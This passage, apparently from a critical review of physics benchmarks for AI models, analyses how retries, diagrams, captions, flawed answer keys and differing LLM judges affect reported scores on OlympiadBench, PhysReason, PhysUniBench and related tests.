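| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.1% | −4.8 | +6.7 |

The plain retry lowered every score by about 4 to 5 points. The models must have spoiled more correct answers than they repaired, perhaps because being asked again suggested that something was wrong. The guided retry raised scores by 1.7 to 6.7 points, with the smallest gains for the strongest models. (DeepSeek-V3's first score seems to come from the full benchmark. Another table in the paper gives 33.60% for PhysReason-mini, which makes little difference.)

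Zhang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that locating errors helps models reason. But in the guided retry, the model also learns that its first attempt was wrong, and the explanation may give away part of the gold solution, because the judge could see that solution when writing the explanation. A third condition, in which the model learns only that its answer is wrong, would show how much the location adds.

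Making several fresh attempts can work better than revising one. In a separate test, Gemini-2.0-Flash attempted each problem eight times, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking chose the best attempt in a tournament. The score rose from 46.52% to 53.06%, a slightly larger gain than with the guided retry, and without using the gold solution. However, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking was the stronger of the two models.

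The guided retry also tests whether errors are independent. DeepSeek-R1 lost 43.4 points on its first attempt and recovered only 1.7 of them, or 4%. If its errors were random slips at a rate of 7% per step, then after correcting its first error it should complete the remaining steps at least 32% of the time, even on hard problems, and so recover about a third of the lost points or more. The guided retry may also have spoiled some correct answers, but even adding back the 4.3 points lost in the plain retry brings the recovery to only about 14%. DeepSeek-R1's errors therefore seem concentrated in problems that it can't solve even with a hint. The reliability of 92–93% would then be an average over problems it handles almost perfectly and problems where it fails repeatedly.

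## Problems with diagrams

Most physics items in the three benchmarks have a diagram. A model may have to read the diagram correctly and then do the physics, but a single score covers both. Some diagrams only repeat the text, so a model can solve those problems without looking at them.

### What a diagram adds

A diagram can show lengths and angles, the direction of a force or current, the layout of a circuit, or the values on a graph. Suppose a 12 V battery is connected to two 6 Ω resistors "as shown", and the solver must find the current from the battery. The answer is 1 A if the resistors are in series and 4 A if they are in parallel, so the solver needs the diagram.

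A simple test is to cover the diagram and check whether the question still has a single answer. Four of PhysUniBench's published examples give different results:

| Question | What the diagram shows | Solvable without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a vector between two corners of a prism in terms of **a**, **b** and **c** | Which edges are **a**, **b** and **c** | No |
| Find the magnetic field midway between two wires, with its sign | Which wire is on the left | Only the size, not the sign |
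| Find the photon energy that hydrogen can't absorb | The energy levels | Yes, if the solver knows the formula −13.6 eV/n² |
| Find the magnetic field at the edge of two colliding beams | A graph of the field | Yes, by calculating it from the data in the text |

In the second question, the wires are 0.3 m apart and carry 1.9 A and 5.1 A out of the page. Their fields at the midpoint are 2.53 and 6.80 μT in opposite directions, so the net field is 4.27 μT. It points down in the answer key but up in the model's published answer. The model may have made a reading error by placing the wires the wrong way round, or a physics error by misapplying the right-hand rule, since either mistake would lead to the same answer.

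### Models that can't take images

The three benchmarks handle diagrams differently when testing text-only models. OlympiadBench tests these models only on questions without images. PhysReason replaces each image with a caption written by another model, Gemini-2.0-Flash. PhysUniBench gives them only the question text.

He and colleagues also report how GPT-4V did on the questions without images. It scored 16.24% on these, compared with 10.74% on all the physics questions. As with PhysUniBench's subfields, the percentages reveal how many questions lie behind them, which makes it possible to calculate a separate score for the questions with images:

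| GPT-4V | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Competition questions (English) | 12.7% of 236 | 10.7% of 456 |
| Exam questions (Chinese) | 23.5% of 115 | 9.4% of 1,483 |
| All | 16.2% of 351 | 9.7% of 1,939 |

The gap between questions with and without images is 14 points on the exam questions but only 2 on the competition questions. OlympiadBench concludes that questions with images are harder. That may well be true, but the two groups contain different questions, so the physics in the questions with images could be harder too.

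Wang and colleagues report that on PhysUniBench's open-ended questions, GPT-4o scored 31.2% with diagrams, while Grok 3 scored 18.1% and DeepSeek V3 scored 16.9% without them. The two text-only totals look slightly too low, because averaging each model's scores on the five difficulty levels gives 22.9% for Grok 3 and 19.6% for DeepSeek V3. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives exactly 31.2%.

The results by subfield are more surprising:

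| Subfield (open-ended) | Grok 3, text only | GPT-4o, with diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Optics | 40.8% | 30.5% |
| Mechanics | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Molecular, atomic and subatomic | 25.3% | 24.1% |
| Electromagnetism | 22.5% | 20.2% |
| Solid state | 10.0% | 47.0% |
| Quantum mechanics | 2.9% | 41.0% |
| Thermodynamics | 2.7% | 39.7% |
| Relativity | 2.1% | 29.8% |

Grok 3 does better than GPT-4o in the first four subfields without receiving any diagrams. Many of these questions must therefore be solvable from the text alone, even in optics, where one would expect ray diagrams to matter.

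Missing diagrams are a less convincing explanation for the scores near zero. Some quantum questions depend on a graph, such as one about a scattering curve whose exponent appears only in the figure. But it would be odd if almost every question in quantum mechanics and thermodynamics needed its diagram when so many in optics did not. On the multiple-choice quantum questions, Grok 3 scores 34.0% and GPT-4o 35.8%, so Grok 3 doesn't seem unusually weak in the subject. A technical fault may have contributed to the low open-ended scores.

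### Captions instead of images

DeepSeek-R1 got the highest score in PhysReason's original tests, 56.75%, using captions instead of the diagrams. The best model that used the images, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, scored 54.73%. About 19% of the problems have no diagram, but even if DeepSeek-R1 had solved all of those, it would still have averaged about 47% on the problems with diagrams.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on PhyX, where GPT-4o wrote the captions:

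| | PhysReason | PhyX (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption writer | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o |
| Caption writer's own score, using images | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| Best score using images | 54.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's score, using captions | 56.8% | 51.2% |

In both cases, DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the model that described the diagrams for it. The captions therefore contained enough information to solve many problems that the models that wrote them got wrong. Those models probably failed on these problems mainly because of weak reasoning rather than trouble interpreting the diagrams.

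These comparisons involve different models, so they can't show whether captions work better than images for the same model. Wang and colleagues tested this on PhysUniBench by replacing the images given to Gemini-2.5-Pro with captions written by GPT-4o. The model's scores rose with short, medium and long captions. The gains were larger in mechanics and atomic physics than in thermodynamics and quantum mechanics.

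Wang and colleagues conclude that Gemini has trouble extracting physical information, such as force arrows and reference frames, from images. Another possible explanation is that the captions contain part of the solution. Under the prompt for the long captions, GPT-4o must explain which aspects of the image are critical for solving a related question. One example in the prompt resolves a weight into components parallel and perpendicular to a slope, which is already a step in the solution.

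A published long caption shows how much this can give away. The question puts charges of +1 nC and −2 nC at opposite corners of a rectangle, 2 cm wide and 1 cm high, and asks for the electric field at the top-left corner. The caption gives the formula E = k|q|/r² and both distances. It also explains that one field points up and the other to the right, and that the solver has to add them as vectors. All that remains is the arithmetic:

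E₁ = 9.0 × 10⁴ N/C

E₂ = 4.5 × 10⁴ N/C

E = √(E₁² + E₂²) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁵ N/C

The gain from long captions therefore probably overstates Gemini's problems with reading diagrams. Wang and colleagues point out that short captions, which have less room for hints, also help. But the short caption for this question only repeats facts already in the question and leaves out the size of the rectangle. A caption like this can't raise the score by supplying missing information, so if it does help, the image itself may have been causing errors.

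Two more tests would help decide between these explanations. If Gemini did just as well with the question text alone, the benefit would come from removing the image, and if it did just as well with the image and the caption together, it would come from the caption.

### Moving information out of the text

Another approach is to keep the image and change the text. PhyX does this with three versions of each question: the full textbook wording, the version without repeated information, and the question alone. These are some of the open-ended scores:

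| Model | Input | Full text | Repetition removed | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Image | 49.0% | 45.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Image | 44.4% | 42.2% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | Image | 33.9% | 32.5% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Caption | 51.8% | 51.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caption | 40.7% | 36.3% | 16.2% |

Shen and colleagues take the falling scores as evidence that multimodal models rely heavily on text and have limited ability to reason from images. The second version doesn't support this very well, because the three multimodal models lost only 1 to 3 points when the repeated information appeared only in the image. They seem to have found most of what they needed there.

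The large drop comes with the third version, which also removes information that the image doesn't contain, so some of its questions may be impossible to answer. The human experts, who scored between 75.6% and 78.9%, attempted only the second version, so their results can't be used to estimate how many. Scores fell about as much for models working from captions as for those using images, which also suggests that missing information causes much of the drop.

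*SeePhys Pro* (2026) uses a more gradual design, with four equivalent versions of each problem that move information step by step from the text into the image. In the resistor problem, for example, the circuit layout might move into the diagram first, followed by the values of 12 V and 6 Ω. Because the physics stays the same, a drop in score across the versions suggests that the model has trouble reading the image. The benchmark follows SeePhys (2025), which ranges from middle-school to doctoral problems and focuses on those that can't be solved without their diagrams.

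Current multimodal models were fragile under these changes. A key difficulty was connecting the symbols and values in a picture to the right physical quantities, which *SeePhys Pro* calls visual variable grounding.

The same work includes a training experiment that used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on separate validation problems could improve even when the training images contained no useful information. The model can't have learned to read diagrams from such images, but it may have become better at solving problems from the text or at giving answers in the expected form. A higher score on diagram problems after training therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at using diagrams.

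### When an extra diagram helps

Xu and colleagues tested whether more visual information helps on PhysElite. Every problem has a diagram of the initial setup, and some worked solutions include process diagrams. The researchers gave six models either a process diagram or a written hint in addition to the setup diagram.

Process diagrams raised the answer-level scores of all six models by 0.3 to 2.7 points, while written hints changed them by between −0.5 and +0.3. Step-level scores rose by 1.7 to 5.5 points with process diagrams. GPT-5.2 had the largest answer-level gain, from 24.0% to 26.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 0.3 points at the answer level, the same as with a hint.

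The models must be getting useful information from the pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can barely read them. Xu and colleagues also argue that diagrams offer something that equivalent text does not, but they don't show that the hints and the diagrams contained the same information. A process diagram taken from the solution may reveal more of it than a vague hint does.

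Text alone is also enough to solve many PhysElite problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, which received no diagrams, solved 26.2% of the problems and came third among the 18 models.

### Measuring reading and solving separately

The most direct approach is to test reading and solving separately. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysScope*, did this with recent models on PhysAlign, a benchmark of 986 physics problems with diagrams. One set of questions checks whether a model recognises what is in the diagram. Another checks whether it assigns each item the right physical role, and the model also has to solve the problem itself. These are the scores of four models without any extra help:

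| Model | Recognising content | Assigning roles | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.24% | 79.06% | 71.08% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.14% | 80.29% | 18.39% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 79.41% | 74.02% | 21.31% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.96% | 67.65% | 69.85% |

Qwen3.5-27B reads the diagrams better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but solves far fewer problems. Even if every recognition error had made Qwen fail a whole problem, those errors would explain only about 16 of the 82 points it lost. Some of the remaining loss may be due to formatting, because missing or unaccepted answers score zero.

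Liu and colleagues describe an error in which a model reads values correctly but uses one where it doesn't apply. For example, a rope makes an angle of 30° in one position and 53° in a later one. The model records both angles but uses 30° in an equation for the later position. To prevent such mistakes, PhysScope makes the model keep a list of facts, each labelled with the object and the stage of the problem it applies to. A program checks these labels, and if the model corrects a fact, the program cancels any conclusions that depended on it.

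In a test on 512 problems with Gemini-3.8-flash, removing the labels and their checks lowered the solving score from 41.15% to 24.31%, while recognition stayed at 93.75%. The model got worse at assigning roles, so the labels may also help it interpret what it recognises. In a separate test on 256 problems, correcting one important fact in the model's list raised the solving score only from 31.92% to 34.29%, while replacing that fact with a wrong one lowered the score to 23.57%.

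PhysScope also helped on PhysUniBench. On a subset of 1,024 problems, Gemini-3.8-flash solved 37.50% directly and 52.15% with PhysScope, a gain of 150 problems without changing the model or the images. Some of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, because PhysScope calls the model at least twice and sometimes lets it try again after a badly formatted reply.

Misreading a diagram usually lowers a score, so GPT-5.2 would probably score higher than its 59.7% on PhysUniBench's open-ended questions if it read every diagram correctly. This score is better evidence that GPT-5.2 can do the physics than that it reads diagrams well, because some of the questions don't require reading the diagram. A low score could reflect poor reading, poor physics or a failure to keep track of which facts apply when, and only separate tests can distinguish these causes.

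## Flawed questions, answer keys and graders

A model can read the diagram and do the physics correctly but still lose the mark because the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong or the grader doesn't recognise the answer. Published scores count these cases as model failures. To find out how common they are, physicists have to check the failures one by one. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, did this for six physics benchmarks. The six did not include OlympiadBench, PhysReason or PhysUniBench, so the results are only indirect evidence about those three.

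### How the audit worked

The team used only text questions with a definite final answer. Reviewers sorted each case into one of three categories:

- **Model error:** the question is sound and the key is right, but the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejected it.
- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the key is wrong.

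Reviewing every answer would have taken too long, so on four of the benchmarks the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed:

| Benchmark | Questions used | Questions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | The 100 (of 500) with public answers | 56 that it failed in all five attempts |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 chosen at random from 833 | 74 that it failed in one attempt |
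| UGPhysics | 100 chosen at random from 5,520 | 22 that it failed in one attempt |
| HLE-Physics | All 202 text questions | 98 that it failed in all five attempts |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | All 50 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | All 56 |

HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, which deals with solids, liquids and other systems of many particles. CritPt consists of small research-style problems.

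Physics PhD students reviewed the first four benchmarks. For the last two, the team matched each question to one specialist and asked them to outline an approach before reading the reference solution. CritPt's official answers are secret, so its reviewers derived their own.

### What the reviewers found

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
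| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases (6%) were clearly the model's fault. Not all 308 were failures, because on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt the reviewers recorded every flawed question, whether or not the model had got it right. All 250 cases from the other four benchmarks were rejected answers, and 12 of these (5%) were model errors.

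The grader errors include the zero that PHYBench's program gave the rope tension answer. Every benchmark had errors, and some are easy to verify. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The answer key gives −√2, but 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be either. The worked solution has the right algebra but makes an arithmetic mistake at the end, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

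Other questions leave out information the solver needs. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol answered that the time can't be determined, and the grader marked this wrong because the answer key says 33 nanoseconds.

Sometimes a question's wording doesn't match what its author probably meant. One UGPhysics question concerns a particle on a spring that moves against a resistance. At a critical value of the resistance, the particle settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The question asks whether the particle could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner with less resistance. The answer key gives "no", but with less resistance the particle can pass through that position sooner and then overshoot. The key would make sense if the question had asked about settling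 without overshoot.

Missing conventions are harder to spot, because an expert may fill them in without noticing. CritPt's challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a model of a magnet in which each spin interacts with its three neighbours through three different spin components. The question sets all three interaction strengths to 1 and asks for the number of lowest-energy states and their energy to three decimal places. But it doesn't give the formula for the energy, and physicists write that formula in two ways. Some use the Pauli matrices σ, and others use the spin operators S = σ/2. Each term multiplies two of these together, and

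SᵢSⱼ = (σᵢ/2)(σⱼ/2) = σᵢσⱼ/4

so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The number of states is the same in both, but a correct calculation of the energy has an even chance of missing the key. The reviewer repaired the question by adding the formula

H = −Σ σᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σ σᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σ σᵢᶻσⱼᶻ

where each sum runs over one of the three kinds of link between neighbours. This settles both the factor of four and the sign, and leaves the physics unchanged.

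Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each CritPt challenge, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The auditors still found flaws in 21 of the 56 challenges they checked.

Physics datasets may be unusually prone to such flaws. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes a clean-up of the reasoning questions in SciKnowEval, a multiple-choice science test. Some items had part of the question listed as an option and marked correct, and others had no correct option. The clean-up removed 19 of the 80 physics questions in the test set but only 2 of the 354 in biology, chemistry and materials science.

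### Scores before and after correction

Ansari and colleagues then tested the models again. They dropped the flawed questions from the first four benchmarks and repaired those in the last two where they could. On all six, an LLM judge compared the new answers with the keys. These are GPT-5.6-Sol's scores:

| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
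| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These are all mean@4 scores except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five attempts. That score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

The original PHYBench score was suspicious even before the audit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, had scored 36.9% on the full set of 500 questions. Before correction, GPT-5.6-Sol was also 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 100 questions in the audit. After correction, both scored about 90%, so the gap seems to have come mainly from how the models wrote their formulas.

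The scores rose for different reasons on different benchmarks. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had earned nothing on the questions that the team dropped, removing them would have raised its score from 26.5% to at most 30.5% (26.5/87) on PHYBench, and from 13.0% to at most 17.6% (13/74) on PRISM-Physics. Nearly all of the increase on these two benchmarks must therefore come from better grading.

On HLE-Physics, the same calculation gives

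47.3% × 202/116 ≈ 82%

which is more than the corrected score of 78.7%. Dropping questions is enough to explain the whole increase, so the result depends on whether those 86 questions really were flawed.

The comparison is cleanest for CMT-Benchmark, because Ansari and colleagues used the same judge before and after the repairs and kept 49 of the 50 questions. Most of the 26-point increase should therefore come from the repairs. But a repair can also make a question easier. One question asks which of four statements about a magnet are true. The reviewer restricted one statement to the case without a field along the spins, which removed a complication, and changed the key from "a, c" to "a, b, c". The model answered "a, b" to the original and "a, b, c" to the repaired version. Ansari and colleagues say their repairs add only what a unique answer requires and do not simplify the intended physics.

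On CritPt, repairing the challenges affected the score much less than how the model was evaluated. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 selected challenges before anyone changed their wording, compared with 32.3% in Artificial Analysis's test of all 70. The 14 missing challenges can't explain the whole gap. Even if the model had failed all of them and the two that the reviewers excluded, its corrected score of 87.5% on the remaining 54 would give 67.5% across all 70.

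This leaves the answer keys, the grader and the test conditions. Outsiders can't tell which mattered most, because CritPt's evaluation service reports only total scores. The new keys may contain errors of their own, since the reviewers could use AI tools while deriving them and might have picked up the same mistakes as the models, though the team made reviewers responsible for verifying their results independently. A separate audit by Anthropic, which Ansari and colleagues cite, provides some outside support. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements and reported a score of 88.4% for its own model, Claude Fable 5.1.

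### How far to trust the corrected scores

The audit was better at finding marks the model had unfairly lost than marks it had unfairly gained. On the first four benchmarks, nobody reviewed the 252 answers that the original graders had marked correct. Some may have been wrong, either because the grader was too lenient or because the model's mistake matched one in the answer key. If just 5% were wrong, the model made about 13 more errors, which would double the number found on these benchmarks.

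The three categories also favour the model, because the reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was flawed, even if the model's reasoning was wrong too. The 5% is therefore a minimum, and it isn't the model's error rate. On the HLE-Physics questions that passed the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol was still wrong in about 21% of its attempts.

Because questions were chosen for removal based on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, that model was almost guaranteed a high score on the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained. It had already solved 104 of them during the audit run, according to the original grader, and reviewers accepted its answers to four more. The other models are a fairer test because their failures played no part in the selection. Claude Fable 5 scored 75.7% on the same 116 questions, up from 47.0% on the full set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.9%, up from 41.0%. Selecting questions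 that suited GPT-5.6-Sol therefore does not fully explain the increase, although strong models tend to succeed on the same questions.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after dropping questions cover different sets of questions. They argue that the dropped questions are not simply the ones the model can't do, because in many cases the model's solution was correct and the answer key was wrong, but they don't say how many. For the repaired benchmarks, they accept that the repairs involve judgment and that the scores may not be strictly comparable.

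Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56 (29%), which a third review settled. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. These include 13 HLE-Physics answers that one reviewer attributed to a benchmark error and the other to a model error. Suppose the third review wrongly dropped all 13 questions and the model always fails them. Restoring them would lower the corrected HLE-Physics score from 78.7% to 70.7%, still far above the original 47.3%.

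If both reviewers made the same mistake, it would not show up as a disagreement. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI, which could have pushed them towards the same verdict.

### Why hard questions have more wrong keys

Nearly 90% of the HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed were flawed. Questions with wrong answer keys are overrepresented among failures, so this percentage can't be extended to the whole benchmark.

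Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. If a model never solves 190 of the 950 sound questions and never matches a wrong key, it leaves 240 questions unsolved. Wrong keys affect 50 of those 240 questions (21%), compared with 5% of the whole benchmark.

In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong and the model never solves a share u of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys among its unsolved questions is

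e / (e + (1 − e)u)

The share grows as models improve. With 5% wrong keys:

| Sound questions the model never solves | Wrong keys among its unsolved questions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

This matters for PhysUniBench's multiple-choice set, which consists of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed 16 times in a row. If Qwen never matched a wrong key, every question with a wrong key would have ended up in this set, and none in the open-ended set. The multiple-choice set has 1,247 of the benchmark's 3,304 questions, so wrong keys would be about 2.6 times as common there as in the benchmark overall. If 5% of all the keys were wrong, the 165 affected questions would make up 13% of the multiple-choice set.

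This is an inference, since no one has published an audit of the set. The real concentration is probably lower, because Qwen may sometimes have matched a wrong key by making the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also say that humans verified all their problems, which should have removed some errors.

GPT-5 chose the option marked correct in 63.6% of the multiple-choice questions, so at most about 36% of the keys can be wrong, unless it often picked wrong answers that matched wrong keys. If 18% of PhysUniBench's questions were flawed, as in the UGPhysics sample, and all the flawed ones had become multiple-choice, they would make up 48% of the multiple-choice set. That is above the 36% limit, so probably either a smaller share of PhysUniBench's questions are flawed, or Qwen could still give the key's answer to many of the flawed ones.

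### Known errors in the three benchmarks

The best evidence of errors concerns OlympiadBench. Physicists at Peking University, who were comparing it with their own benchmark, examined 36 randomly chosen physics questions whose answers are formulas. They judged 14 of them (39%) to have ambiguous wording or a wrongly extracted answer. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%, and it may be lower for questions with numerical answers. The group had an interest in finding faults in a rival benchmark, but the two cases they published in full are both clearly flawed.

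In problem 1216, the solver has to use dimensional analysis to find the power P radiated by a charge q with acceleration a. The answer is

P = Kq²a²/(ε₀c³)

where c is the speed of light, ε₀ is the electric constant and K is a number that dimensional analysis can't determine. The usual method starts by writing P = a^α q^β c^γ ε₀^δ and then works out the four exponents. Whoever extracted the answer copied this first line instead of the result, so a model that finds the exponents fails.

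Problem 1015 asks how fast air must rise to stop a soap bubble from falling. It tells the solver to use only the density ρₛ and thickness t of the soap film, the bubble's radius R₀, the viscosity of air η and the gravitational acceleration g. With these quantities the answer is

u = 2ρₛR₀tg/(3η)

The key has an extra term containing the surface tension, the air pressure and the density of air, none of which are on the list. With the values given earlier in the problem, this term changes the speed by only about 0.4%. But the grader compares formulas exactly, so it rejects the answer of a model that follows the instructions.

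The OlympiadBench release notes don't list the corrections made in the 2024 updates. In June 2025, the benchmark's code repository had five open issues. Issues can concern anything from a wrong answer key to a broken download link, so the number is weak evidence about the quality of the questions.

There is less evidence about errors in PhysReason. Zhang and colleagues' dataset page on Hugging Face showed one closed discussion and no open ones, but users may not report the errors they find. The unsolved equation in the two-ball solution is harmless.

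Translation may be a bigger concern, since many of PhysReason's problems were not originally in English. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 59 Estonian olympiad problems, in Estonian and in the organisers' own English translations. The model solved 18 in Estonian and only 8 in English. Yang attributes the difference to changes in wording and notation during translation. Alternatively, the model may have seen the Estonian originals, which have been online for years. Either way, a problem may not stay equally hard even when it is translated carefully.

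PhysUniBench's published examples include the question about heated bars, which has a wrong key and two identical options. Many of the reference answers to the open-ended questions are whole paragraphs, so Yang had to extract the final values into a clean list before a judge could use them. A grader that works from the original paragraphs has to find the final answer in the reference as well as in the model's response.

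### The same answers with a different judge

Judges can differ by far more than the 7.5 points between the two that graded GPT-5.2 on PhysUniBench. Yang had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade several models' responses, and then had Qwen3-32B grade the same responses with the same instructions. The first number in each cell is the score from Sonnet and the second is the score from Qwen:

| Model | PhysReason | PhysUniBench (English, open-ended) | OlympiadBench (English) |
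|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1% → 62.2% | 32.8% → 54.2% | 53.9% → 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% → 49.1% | 35.3% → 52.3% | 39.3% → 40.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.3% → 22.9% | 23.5% → 37.7% | 13.4% → 21.7% |
| Physics-R1 | 32.2% → 51.9% | 37.0% → 52.5% | not available |

Physics-R1 is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Yang trained on physics problems. On PhysReason, it beats Qwen3-VL-32B by 7 points when Sonnet is the judge and loses by 10 points when Qwen is the judge.

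The two judges gave the same verdict on only 61% of Qwen3-VL-32B's PhysReason solutions, so at least one judge was wrong about each of the remaining solutions. Yang calls Qwen3-32B the more lenient judge, but has human grades only for a different set of problems, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate. Qwen3-32B might also favour models from its own family, since the two Qwen models gained more on PhysReason than InternVL3-8B did.

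The scoring rule probably widens the gap between the judges. On PhysReason and PhysUniBench, Yang counts a problem as solved only if the judge accepts every part of the answer. If each problem had three independent parts, a judge that accepted 63% of parts would produce a score of 25% (0.63³), and one that accepted 85% would produce 61% (0.85³). On OlympiadBench, the judges gave one verdict per problem and differed much less. But they also gave one verdict per problem on Yang's own set of olympiad problems and still differed by 15 to 32 points, so the scoring rule can't be the only cause.

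The OlympiadBench scores have a separate flaw, because Yang tested the models on about two thirds of the questions without the accompanying diagrams. Yang left the diagrams out on the grounds that the public release contains only text, but He and colleagues supply a folder of images with the questions.

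## Scores since 2024 and comparison with human contestants

In February 2024, the best model answered about one in ten of OlympiadBench's physics questions correctly. By May 2026, an open model with 32 billion parameters was solving more than half of the English ones. Progress on PhysReason and PhysUniBench is harder to follow, because later tests changed the questions, the scoring rule or the grader. These are the first and latest results that bear on each benchmark:

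| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench physics | Feb 2024 | GPT-4V | 10.7% | All 2,290 open-ended | Fixed rules |
| OlympiadBench physics | Feb 2024 | GPT-4V | 11.4% | English only | Fixed rules |
| OlympiadBench physics | May 2026 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.9% | English only, most diagrams missing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| PhysReason | Feb 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.8% | All 1,200, with partial credit | DeepSeek-V3 |
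| PhysReason | May 2026 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1% | No partial credit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| PhysReason | May 2026 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.2% | No partial credit | Qwen3-32B |
| PhysUniBench | Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 59.7% | All 2,057 open-ended | GPT-4o |
| PhysUniBench | Nov 2026 | Gemini-3.8-flash | 37.5% | 1,024 | GPT-6 Astra where answers need interpretation |

### OlympiadBench

OlympiadBench (He et al., 2024) tested five multimodal models. GPT-4V had the highest physics score at 10.74%, about twice the 5.09% of second-place Qwen-VL-Max. Gemini-Pro-Vision scored 2.45%, and the two open models scored 2.08% and 1.46%.

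The closest later comparison is Yang's test on the English competition problems, where Qwen3-VL-32B scored 53.9%, compared with GPT-4V's earlier 11.4%. Yang's test graded answers with an LLM judge instead of fixed rules, which accounts for some of the rise but not most of it. Even if the rules had rejected half of GPT-4V's correct answers, its true score would have been only about 23%. Qwen3-VL-32B also got its score without most of the diagrams.

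*TIRE* (2026), which presents a method for generating physics problems, uses an even smaller part of the benchmark. It tests models on the 236 English questions without diagrams, about a tenth of the questions that a program can grade. It does use the official grader, so its results can be compared with GPT-4V's 12.71% on the same questions.

### When "OlympiadBench" means mathematics

The overall score that He and colleagues give for GPT-4V is 17.97%, which combines 21.70% in mathematics with 10.74% in physics. Physics makes up about a third of the questions behind that average, and far less when a test leaves out the questions with images. On the text-only questions, GPT-4V scored 31.01% in mathematics, 16.24% in physics and 29.07% overall. If f is the share of physics questions, then

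31.01(1 − f) + 16.24f = 29.07

and f is 13%. A text-only "OlympiadBench score" is therefore almost entirely a mathematics score.

Overall scores can make unequal models look nearly equal. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small text-only model for mathematics, has an overall score of 17.02%, just below GPT-4V's 17.97%, but its score covers only the text-only questions. On those questions, GPT-4V leads by 12 percentage points overall and by 16.24% to 9.97% in physics.

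OlympiadBench's mathematics and physics results are easy to mix up. PhysUniBench, for example, cites OlympiadBench in its introduction as one of its sources for the claim that models have reached human-level accuracy on olympiad mathematics, then cites it again in the next paragraph for GPT-4V's 10.74% in physics. The name of the data file is the safest guide to what a score covers. OE_TO_physics_en_COMP contains open-ended, text-only physics questions in English from competitions, and the corresponding mathematics file has "maths" in its name.

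### PhysReason

In the original tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.75%, slightly ahead of Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (54.73%) and o3-mini-high (53.32%). The best model without extended reasoning, Gemini-2.0-Pro, scored 47.88%.

Some of the published averages are wrong. PhysReason's four classes have 300 problems each, so a model's average should be the mean of its four class scores. For two models it is several points lower:

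| Model | Knowledge | Easy | Medium | Hard | Published average | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 41.92% | 24.04% | 15.97% | 4.83% | 16.96% | 21.69% |
| QvQ-72B | 62.44% | 53.74% | 28.18% | 14.30% | 32.67% | 39.67% |

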